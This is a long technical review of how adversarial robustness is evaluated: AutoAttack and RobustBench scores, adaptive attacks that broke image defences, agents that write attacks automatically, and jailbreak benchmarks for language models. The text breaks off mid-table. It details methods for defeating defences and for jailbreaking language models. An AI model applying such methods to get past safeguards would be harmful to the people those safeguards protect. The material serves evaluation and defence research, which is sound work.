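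Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead with 75.28%, and the network it builds on would be second with 73.71%. With the stronger attack, MeanSparse drops to 73.10% and second place. Both models' scores are upper bounds on their robust accuracy, so they don't prove which model is more robust, but there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse improved the network.

The neural ODE defence contains a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Evaluators made adversarial examples on the network the defence builds on and transferred them to the defended model. Together with AutoAttack, these examples reduced its accuracy to 64.20%. Under AutoAttack alone, it would rank fifth instead of sixteenth. The k-Winners-Take-All network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only its strongest signals. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and another run of Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy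 from 18.50% to 7.40%.

RobustBench marks AutoAttack's results for the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All as potentially unreliable, but not those for the MeanSparse models. The automatic warning appears only when Square Attack outperforms the gradient-based attacks, so it misses defences that withstand both.

Agreement between the two columns may mean only that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. The "best known" column also omits some published results. AutoAE, Liu and colleagues' automatically built set of attacks, reduced one model's accuracy to 66.53%, but the column still lists 66.56% for that model.

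### Do small images and ε = 8/255 represent real use?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the benchmark's attacks are unrealistically strong, meaning that they change images so much that a simple detector can spot the changes. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains, and a random forest then classifies the image as altered or unaltered. They count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and escapes the detector.

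Without the detector, every attack in the table succeeded on at least 95% of images. These are the success rates with it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

PGD was about as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the detectability comes from the large ℓ∞ budget rather than from AutoAttack itself. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, and a tiny change is enough to fool a network without adversarial training, like the one Lorenz and colleagues attacked. Fooling the models on RobustBench takes larger changes, which may be easier to detect, but the experiment did not include those models.

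The attacks also weren't designed to avoid the detector. A classifier with a detector is a new defence, and a fair white-box test would let the attacker target both parts. If half of the detector's CIFAR-10 test images were unaltered, its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of those unaltered images. The experiment therefore shows that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, which matters to someone who wants to deploy a detector, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard evaluates classifiers incorrectly.

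Lorenz and colleagues also object that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones. In their tests, AutoAttack became easier to detect as resolution increased, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stayed about as hard to detect. RobustBench partly addresses this with a separate ImageNet leaderboard that uses half the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues also found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more robust on similar photographs from other sources, but this isn't evidence about large photographs.

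A better argument that 8/255 is too large comes from a 2024 scaling study. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets from earlier work that should leave an image's true class unchanged. The study showed people the altered images that its best model had misclassified, and they got many of them wrong too. It calls such images invalid because the attack has changed what they seem to show. Its scaling laws also predict that accuracy will level off below 100%, however large the models become. Since people also make mistakes on these images, a score of 73.71% should not be read as 26 points short of human performance.

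RobustBench's website justifies studying ℓp robustness partly by its other uses, such as transfer learning and making models easier to interpret. Croce and colleagues say a good RobustBench score does not guarantee that a model will be safe in real deployment.

Some researchers have responded to the criticism by using weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, cites Lorenz and colleagues and uses FGSM and PGD for its main results. The study describes AutoAttack as too successful, because the attack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Weaker attacks separate these models, but part of the difference may come from how hard each model is to attack with PGD. A strong attack with a smaller ε would separate them without this problem.

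### Judging models at every perturbation size

Scionis and colleagues object to any leaderboard that uses a single ε. They prefer a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, because two models' curves can cross. Suppose we know the smallest change, in brightness levels, that makes each of two models misclassify three images:

| Model | Smallest changes | Accuracy at ε = 4 levels | Accuracy at ε = 8 levels | Average change |
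|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6 and 10 | 67% | 33% | 6 |
| B | 5, 5 and 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Best model for each image | 5, 6 and 10 | 100% | 33% | 7 |

Model B wins at four levels and model A at eight. To rank them without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They take the highest of the models' smallest changes for each image, as in the last row, and draw the curve of this imaginary best model. A real model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best one:

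$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_{\text{best}}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}$$

Here ρ is robust accuracy, and ε_max is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. The area under each curve equals the average change, so model A scores 6/7 = 0.86 and model B scores 5/7 = 0.71. The index avoids the need to choose one budget, but it weights all budgets up to ε_max equally, including those large enough to change what an image shows. Model B is still the better choice for a user who cares only about changes of up to four levels. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

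#### Building the attack sets

A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve, so Scionis and colleagues use minimum-norm attacks. They also adapted Auto-PGD for this purpose by shrinking the budget for an image after each success and enlarging it after a failure.

The algorithm starts with an empty set of attacks and a query budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. At each step it compares the options for giving more passes to each attack, and chooses the one that moves the set furthest toward the best known curves per additional pass. Suppose 100 passes of one attack would raise the average optimality score by 0.5 points and 400 passes of another would raise it by 1.2. The algorithm chooses the first, which gains 0.5 points per 100 passes instead of 0.3. The method is greedy, so it may miss the best combination.

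In the resulting set for ℓ∞ and 4,000 passes, FMN uses 800 passes and the new Auto-PGD uses 3,200, including restarts. The larger sets extend the smaller ones.

#### Results on new models

Scionis and colleagues built the sets on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table shows the number of test models, out of 13, on which the largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack.

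| Norm | Whole curve | Robust accuracy at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

The first column is less certain than the second because AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, the new set's average optimality was only about a third of a point higher than AutoAttack's, so the interpolation could explain some of the lead. For a single score at 8/255, AutoAttack remains the better choice. On these models, it needed at most about 6,700 passes per image under ℓ∞, compared with 12,000 for the largest set.

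Rankings changed with the perturbation budget ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. These numbers probably exaggerate the problem, because at the very small and very large budgets in the range, models can have almost the same accuracy, and a few images can change their order.

Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that cross beyond the usual budget, on ImageNet. Their results imply at least one more crossing, on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, a model by Cui and colleagues had higher robust accuracy than one by Gowal and colleagues (67.9% against 66.7%), but it had a lower DOI score (83.8% against 87.7%). The Gowal model can have the larger area only if its curve is higher at some other budget. It ranks first by DOI, although two models have higher robust accuracy at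 8/255.

The choice of norm mattered more than the choice of ε for some models. The Gowal model, adversarially trained under ℓ∞, ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ but fourteenth under ℓ1 and sixteenth under ℓ2. A model trained under ℓ1 ranked first under ℓ1, third under ℓ2 and sixteenth under ℓ∞. A RobustBench rank is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of perturbation.

Rankings can also change when ε stays the same and the attack gets stronger. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 image models with 10 and 200 steps of PGD. One model kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while another lost only two percentage points. Robustness after 10 steps did not predict which models would lose most. Using a standard attack such as AutoAttack reduces this problem, but a robustness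 curve measured with a weak attack would be wrong at every ε.

### Cheaper alternatives to AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses about 9,700 passes on an image it fails to break. Several fixed alternatives match or slightly improve on its results with far fewer passes.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) introduces a better way to choose target classes. AutoAttack picks its nine target classes by their logits and may miss an easier one. For each of the 100 classes with the highest logits, MALT divides the gap between its logit and the predicted class's by how fast that gap changes with the image. FAB uses the same distance estimate, but MALT computes it only once, at the original image. MALT then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine classes with the smallest estimated distances. In one ImageNet example, the class that worked had the 52nd-highest logit. MALT has little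 to offer on CIFAR-10, because AutoAttack already targets every wrong class there.

Adaptive Auto Attack (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*) saves time in two ways. It records which starting directions led to successful attacks in the first round and favours similar ones later. It also stops attacking the images with the lowest loss, which are usually the hardest to break, and spends the remaining steps on the others. By the later rounds it has dropped more than 90% of the images. If it drops an image that more steps would have broken, that image counts as robust.

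AutoAE chooses its attacks greedily, as Scionis and colleagues do, but for one fixed perturbation size ε. Liu and colleagues built its set of ℓ∞ attacks using a model ranked 49th on RobustBench, and the attacks still worked well against the top-ranked models.

| Method | Cost | Change in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MALT | 1,900 passes; 3.4 to 5.2 times as fast in practice | 0 to 0.07 points lower on nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models |
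| Adaptive Auto Attack | About a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes | 0.1 points lower on average on 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models |
| AutoAE | At most 1,000 iterations | 0.01 to 0.09 points lower on the ten best CIFAR-10 models of early 2022 |

The improvements in accuracy are so small that they matter only when comparing nearly tied models. The reduction in computation is more useful, especially for developers who test many versions of a model. Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with similar computation, but the April 2026 leaderboard still used AutoAttack.

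None of the three alternatives includes a gradient-free attack, so using them for a leaderboard that accepts new kinds of defence would be risky. RobustBench would also lose its automatic warning, which depends on comparing the gradient-free Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks.

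## Which defences can AutoAttack misjudge, and how do adaptive attacks correct it?

AutoAttack works best on a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image and whose gradients show how to change that answer. RobustBench excludes most defences that don't meet these conditions, but researchers often publish AutoAttack scores for them, and these scores can be far too high. Developers who repeatedly test a defence against AutoAttack may also unintentionally select a version on which its four attacks happen to fail. Adaptive attacks, each designed against a particular defence, can expose such failures.

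### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack has included automatic checks for unsuitable models since September 2021, according to the README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The software prints a warning in these cases:

| Problem | How the software detects it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | It runs the model several times on the same images and compares the results | One run doesn't show how often an altered image fools the model |
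| Probabilities instead of logits | The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 | Rounding can remove the gradient |
| Zero gradients | The gradient of the loss is exactly zero for some images | Gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow |
| Optimisation at test time | The model computes gradients while it classifies | The attack may miss part of the defence |
| Square Attack does best | It lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks | The model probably masks its gradients |
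| Too few classes | The data has fewer classes than the attacks need | The DLR loss is undefined |

The evaluation continues after most of these warnings and still produces a score. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) calls the warning about randomness easy to miss. It also criticises the warning's advice to switch to the "rand" version, because that version's gradient-based attacks can fail on a randomised model that also masks its gradients. The models in the study masked their gradients even though every part of them was differentiable. A defence may also trigger no warning, as happened with the MeanSparse models.

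### Thirteen defences that their developers had already tested

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To examine whether the better tests had led to better defences, they chose thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all thirteen.

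Tramèr and colleagues' attacks defeated every defence they tested. Most of the defences added no robustness, since accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. Before publication, they contacted the developers and offered them code or adversarial examples. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Nearly all of the original papers had tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two parts of each defence that mattered and attacked those. Their successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. One defence, based on error-correcting codes, ended with the function log(exp(y)). Mathematically this equals y, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and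 the defence failed once they removed the function.

### From a defence's mechanism to a matching attack

AutoAttack did poorly on the k-Winners-Take-All defence by Xiao and colleagues, but an evaluator can derive an attack from the defence's design. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version that kept a tenth of the outputs.

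Suppose a layer has the outputs 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50 and keeps the two largest. The third output becomes zero, so the gradient contains no information about it. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.52, it replaces the second, and the next layer's input changes abruptly. Across a whole network, these switches make the loss jump repeatedly as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues found jumps when they changed the image by less than 0.1%. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps, so an attacker can't use it to find which jumps raise the loss.

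The original paper claimed 13.1% accuracy for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its evaluation used gradient-based attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

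They concluded that the attack should measure the loss at points far enough apart to include the jumps. In one dimension, suppose the loss is 1.0 below x = 0.5 and 1.4 above it. At x = 0.45 the gradient is zero. But the loss is 1.4 at 0.55 and 1.0 at 0.35, which gives an estimated slope of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and tells the attacker to increase x. For a whole image, a standard estimate of this kind uses random perturbations $\delta_j$ with standard deviation σ:

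$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \big[ L(x+\delta_j,\, y) - L(x-\delta_j,\, y) \big]$$

The paper's printed formula has gradients in place of the losses, but the text describes a black-box attack that uses finite differences. Tramèr and colleagues set σ to 8/255 and M to 20,000 and ran the attack for 100 steps. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone would have kept accuracy far higher, so the defence had made the adversarially trained network less robust.

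The attack needs about two million runs of the model per image, roughly 200 times as many as AutoAttack.

### Choosing the right objective

A second defence in the study, "The Odds are Odd", has useful gradients, but attacking it requires a different objective. It tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image and measuring how far the predicted class's lead over the other classes falls.

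Suppose an ordinary image has a lead of 5, and noise reduces it to 4.5. PGD keeps raising the loss after the model's answer has changed, so it may produce a lead of 20 for the wrong class. Noise then reduces that lead to 8. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, and noise pushes the image back across the boundary. Both kinds of adversarial example lose much more of their lead than the ordinary image does, so the detector can flag them.

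Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial examples with an ordinary lead. They took an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match its logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The original paper claimed that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over random noise, the detector caught none. The defence's developers had tried PGD with the same averaging, but they kept the usual loss, which rewards a suspiciously large lead for the wrong class. AutoAttack doesn't solve this problem either, because none of its four attacks is designed to evade a detector.

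### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification attempts to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first adds random noise ξ to the image:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; \xi$$

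The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the attacker's perturbation. The parameter α controls the amount of noise. Too little leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the image's content.

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench had about 66% at the time. But DiffPure is random and runs the diffusion model many times for each image. Computing an exact gradient in the usual way requires storing the intermediate results of every run, which takes too much memory. DiffPure's evaluation used the adjoint method instead, which reconstructs those results by solving a second differential equation backwards. Numerical errors in the solver make the gradient inaccurate.

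Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the computer can store everything and compute the gradient directly. The surrogate is an approximation too, but it gave much better results. They tested DiffPure on 512 images at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Method for computing gradients | Robust accuracy |
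|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.84% |

The first and third rows use the same attack, so the 27.5-point difference comes from the gradients alone. Lee and Kim found a similar problem in SODEF, which passes the network's features through a differential equation. The network with SODEF kept 57.76% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.28% when it used direct gradients. The same network without SODEF kept 53.69%.

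Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for purification defences. Later attacks that also scored each image on a single run reduced DiffPure's accuracy only slightly further. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy for a DiffPure model that had 71.29% in the original paper and 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found errors in all the earlier code for computing exact gradients. Rounding made some programs run the diffusion model at slightly different timesteps in the forward and backward passes. Most attacks averaged too few random runs, so their gradients were noisy. Newer defences generate a clean image from pure noise and use the input only as a guide, so an attacker can influence the result only through this guidance. The most serious omission in the earlier code was to ignore the guidance when computing gradients.

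With these errors fixed and up to 128 random runs per gradient, AutoAttack did much better than in earlier evaluations, and better than attacks designed for purification. So much of its earlier weakness came from the gradients evaluators had supplied, and the extra complications in the specialised attacks had made them weaker overall.

#### Scoring one random run

The earlier evaluations had also purified each finished adversarial example only once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. If an altered image fools the model in 20% of runs, this test usually counts it as robust. But an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already criticised single-run scoring for this reason. When Kassis and colleagues counted an image as broken if the classifier got it wrong in any of several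 runs, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

That figure is not directly comparable with scores for deterministic models. Repeated runs also give the model more chances to misclassify an unaltered image. If it does so in 5% of runs, it has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten runs. Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the system. A spam filter may let senders try as often as they like, whereas a login system may block users after a few failures.

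Randomness may account for most of purification's apparent robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the study behind AutoAttackFix, tested an attacker who also knows the random numbers. It concluded that the purifiers mainly evade the attack's direction and are poor at removing the perturbation.

Kassis and colleagues proposed purifying several copies of an image and taking a majority vote, which restored some robustness to norm-bounded attacks. They then reduced this defence's accuracy to about zero too, using smooth perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together. The perturbed image has to look similar to the original, but the changes don't have to stay within an ℓ∞ budget, so this result uses a different threat model from the 8/255 scores.

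*TARO* (2026) presents a new purifier that did much better under this attack than two standard purifiers, whose accuracy fell to 0.0%. Its developers ran the test themselves, and DiffPure's history suggests waiting for an independent attack on the new purifier before trusting the result.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent dispute shows that adaptive attacks can also misjudge a defence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence that needs no adversarial training. The defence copies the image at several resolutions, adds noise and passes the copies through one network. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each produce logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines these logits.

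CrossMax is designed to stop one fooled layer from deciding the answer. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" these logits:

| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's highest | Dog, after subtracting the layer's highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer B | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Plain average | 2.3 | 4 | – | – |
| Second-highest value | – | – | 0 | −1 |

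The average gives "dog" because layer C is so confident. CrossMax next subtracts the highest value in each column, which is zero here, and takes one of the top values for each class. Taking the second-highest gives "cat", but the released code takes the third-highest. The rule also masks gradients. Here the final scores depend only on layer B, so the gradient gives an attacker no information about how to fool layer A.

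Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the attack in the original evaluation was strong enough, using a test by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. An attack that misses any of these examples is too weak. The original attack code found them for only 60% of the images.

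They then built a stronger attack in stages. The main idea was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, compute adversarial examples on that easier model and transfer them to the real one. They trained the defence with its official code and tested 100 images from each dataset at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
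| Transfer from the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The sample is small, but sampling error at these accuracies is only a few points, far less than the drop. A second group, including AutoAttack's creators Croce and Hein, got similar results by adapting Auto-PGD in the same way. Taking the better attack for each image lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

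These figures are corrected. An earlier version of the critique reported accuracy near zero, but Fort discovered that its attack violated the perturbation limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow by 8/255 per round, up to 160/255. The critics acknowledged the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack.

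In his reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. He used a stronger model that combines all 54 layers, so his figure doesn't contradict the critics' 13.6%. Both are far below AutoAttack's estimate of 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows. He showed a lecture audience altered pictures of a house and the sea, and most people agreed with the model that the first showed a road and the second a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two pictures and a short list of possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable. The original paper treated interpretable perturbations as a sign of robustness, but attacks on this defence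 can produce them even though it is not very robust.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. Later software searched automatically through combinations of known attacks, losses and changes to the network. AI agents can also read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

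*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this. It starts with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years on a large preprint server and narrows them down to 211 varied image defences with public code. The code from only 46 papers could be made to run, which gave 51 implementations. For comparison, the benchmark adds 24 defences rewritten in short, clear code as exercises for a Google course.

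The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on an image and get its class probabilities.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable.
3. Try FGSM, to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend the attack to many steps, as in PGD.

A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. The last two rows come from the later conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

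| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents together | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures therefore came from trouble with the code, before the agent had run any attack. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 doesn't have. When a defence masked its gradients and PGD failed, the agent never found a remedy, which an adaptive attack requires.

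Even a perfect attacker might score below 100%, because some of the defences may be truly robust. The adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues, for instance, would survive AutoAttack by this measure, with 44.04% against a threshold of 43.57%. The agents may also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much.

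These results are also old. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public results page, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 37% is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have designed attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every new defence should have to withstand such an agent.

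### Fixed suites or adaptive attacks?

Unlike AutoAttack scores, scores from adaptive attacks often can't be compared across papers. A defence that several experts attacked for weeks may score lower than a less robust one that its own developers attacked for an afternoon, so a ranking based on such scores would partly measure the attackers' skill and patience. Newly written attack code can also contain errors, as the first critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed. In a widely used suite, such errors would probably have been fixed long ago.

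Developers know in advance what AutoAttack will do, so its results become less informative the more they rely on it while developing a defence. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is still strong evidence against a defence, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence in its favour if the defence uses randomness, purification or unusual layers.

An evaluator can start with AutoAttack, which may break the defence with little effort. If the defence survives, the evaluator writes an adaptive attack for its particular mechanism and counts an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it. Zhang and colleagues think that this second stage rarely needs new ideas any more, and that evaluators should apply known techniques one after another until the defence breaks or they have none left to try.

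For ordinary adversarially trained models, the second stage usually changes little. Adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks for years, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to larger models.

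## Is there a standard attack suite for language models?

No attack suite for language models is as widely accepted as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. Several benchmarks and toolboxes offer shared prompts, attacks and scoring rules, but none has become the usual first test of a new defence. Maple, Yucel and colleagues found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) that published results were still hard to compare because studies used different prompts, attacks, models and scoring.

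Most of this work deals with jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as an email, that diverts it from the user's task. Papers usually report an attack success rate, so a lower number is better for the defender.

### Why AutoAttack does not carry over

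Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. For images, the budget ε rules out trivial successes, but jailbreaks have no natural equivalent. Instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so the attacker may write anything at any length. Limiting the number of changed words would not keep the meaning fixed, since "How do I kill a wasp?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" differ by one word.

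Text is also discrete. PGD can raise a pixel value by 2/255, but a word can't change by a small amount, so gradients are a much poorer guide. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack on language models, needs 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes per prompt with its default settings. That is more than 25 times the maximum number of passes AutoAttack makes for an image.

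Many leading models are available only through a company's online service, which provides no gradients. The company may also update the model without notice, so researchers can't be sure they are repeating a test on the same system. Automated attacks find worst cases better than people do on images, but Rando and colleagues report that people still do better on language models.

The correct label is the hardest part of an image test to replace when testing language models. A program can check whether a classifier answered "cat", but deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement. Evaluators usually leave this to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and that attacks can also fool judges. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a near-perfect score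 because both models miss the same harmful answers.

### HarmBench and later tools

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a common test, *HarmBench*. They found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and showed that changing only the length of the model's answers could change the success rate by up to 30%. They therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), made the model always choose its most likely next token, and trained a judge for everyone to use. They also wrote 510 harmful requests and reserved 410 of them for testing.

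Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack did badly on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Robustness varied greatly between model families, but within a family it did not vary with model size.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolbox, closer to ART than to AutoAttack. It has 12 attacks, and its companion package, JudgeZoo, has 13 judges. It records the queries, time and computation an attack uses, with separate figures for finding a prompt and for sampling answers. The user still chooses the attacks, the judge and the computation limit.

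Its developers also corrected errors in older code. For example, some programs accepted token sequences that no typed text could produce. Such corrections raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. Beyer and colleagues showed that ordinary settings also matter. When they ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups that included a system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and was 47% without one.

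Two newer projects standardize more of the test. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published papers into runnable attacks and tests them all with the same data, procedure and judging. Success rates for its 30 attacks were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, although large differences in both directions can cancel out in an average. The MLCommons benchmark, from an industry consortium, is the most complete attempt so far.

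| | Prompts | Attacks | Judge | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 fixed requests | 18 supplied | Fixed and public | Answer length fixed, attack cost not tracked |
| AdversariaLLM | Choice of existing datasets | Choice of 12 | Choice of 13 | Recorded but not fixed |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 fixed requests | 12, kept secret | Fixed, with its configuration kept secret | One answer to each attacked prompt |

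MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to limit misuse and to prevent developers from training against them. As a result, only authorised reviewers can check how it arrived at its results, whereas anyone can check an AutoAttack score because the code is public.

Maple and colleagues tested eight models with public weights. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and to 18.65% of requests under attack, averaged over the eleven attacks they report. As in DEEPSEC, the average understates the danger, because role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several other categories did so only 12% to 15% of the time.

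Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. This couldn't happen if the score took the worst case across the attacks and the plain request. The benchmark also uses only known attacks and doesn't adapt them to the model under test, so a good grade shows little beyond resistance to those attacks.

### How much the judge changes the score

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share α of the attacked prompts. The judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. The expected success rate is then

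$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Their example implies these numbers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
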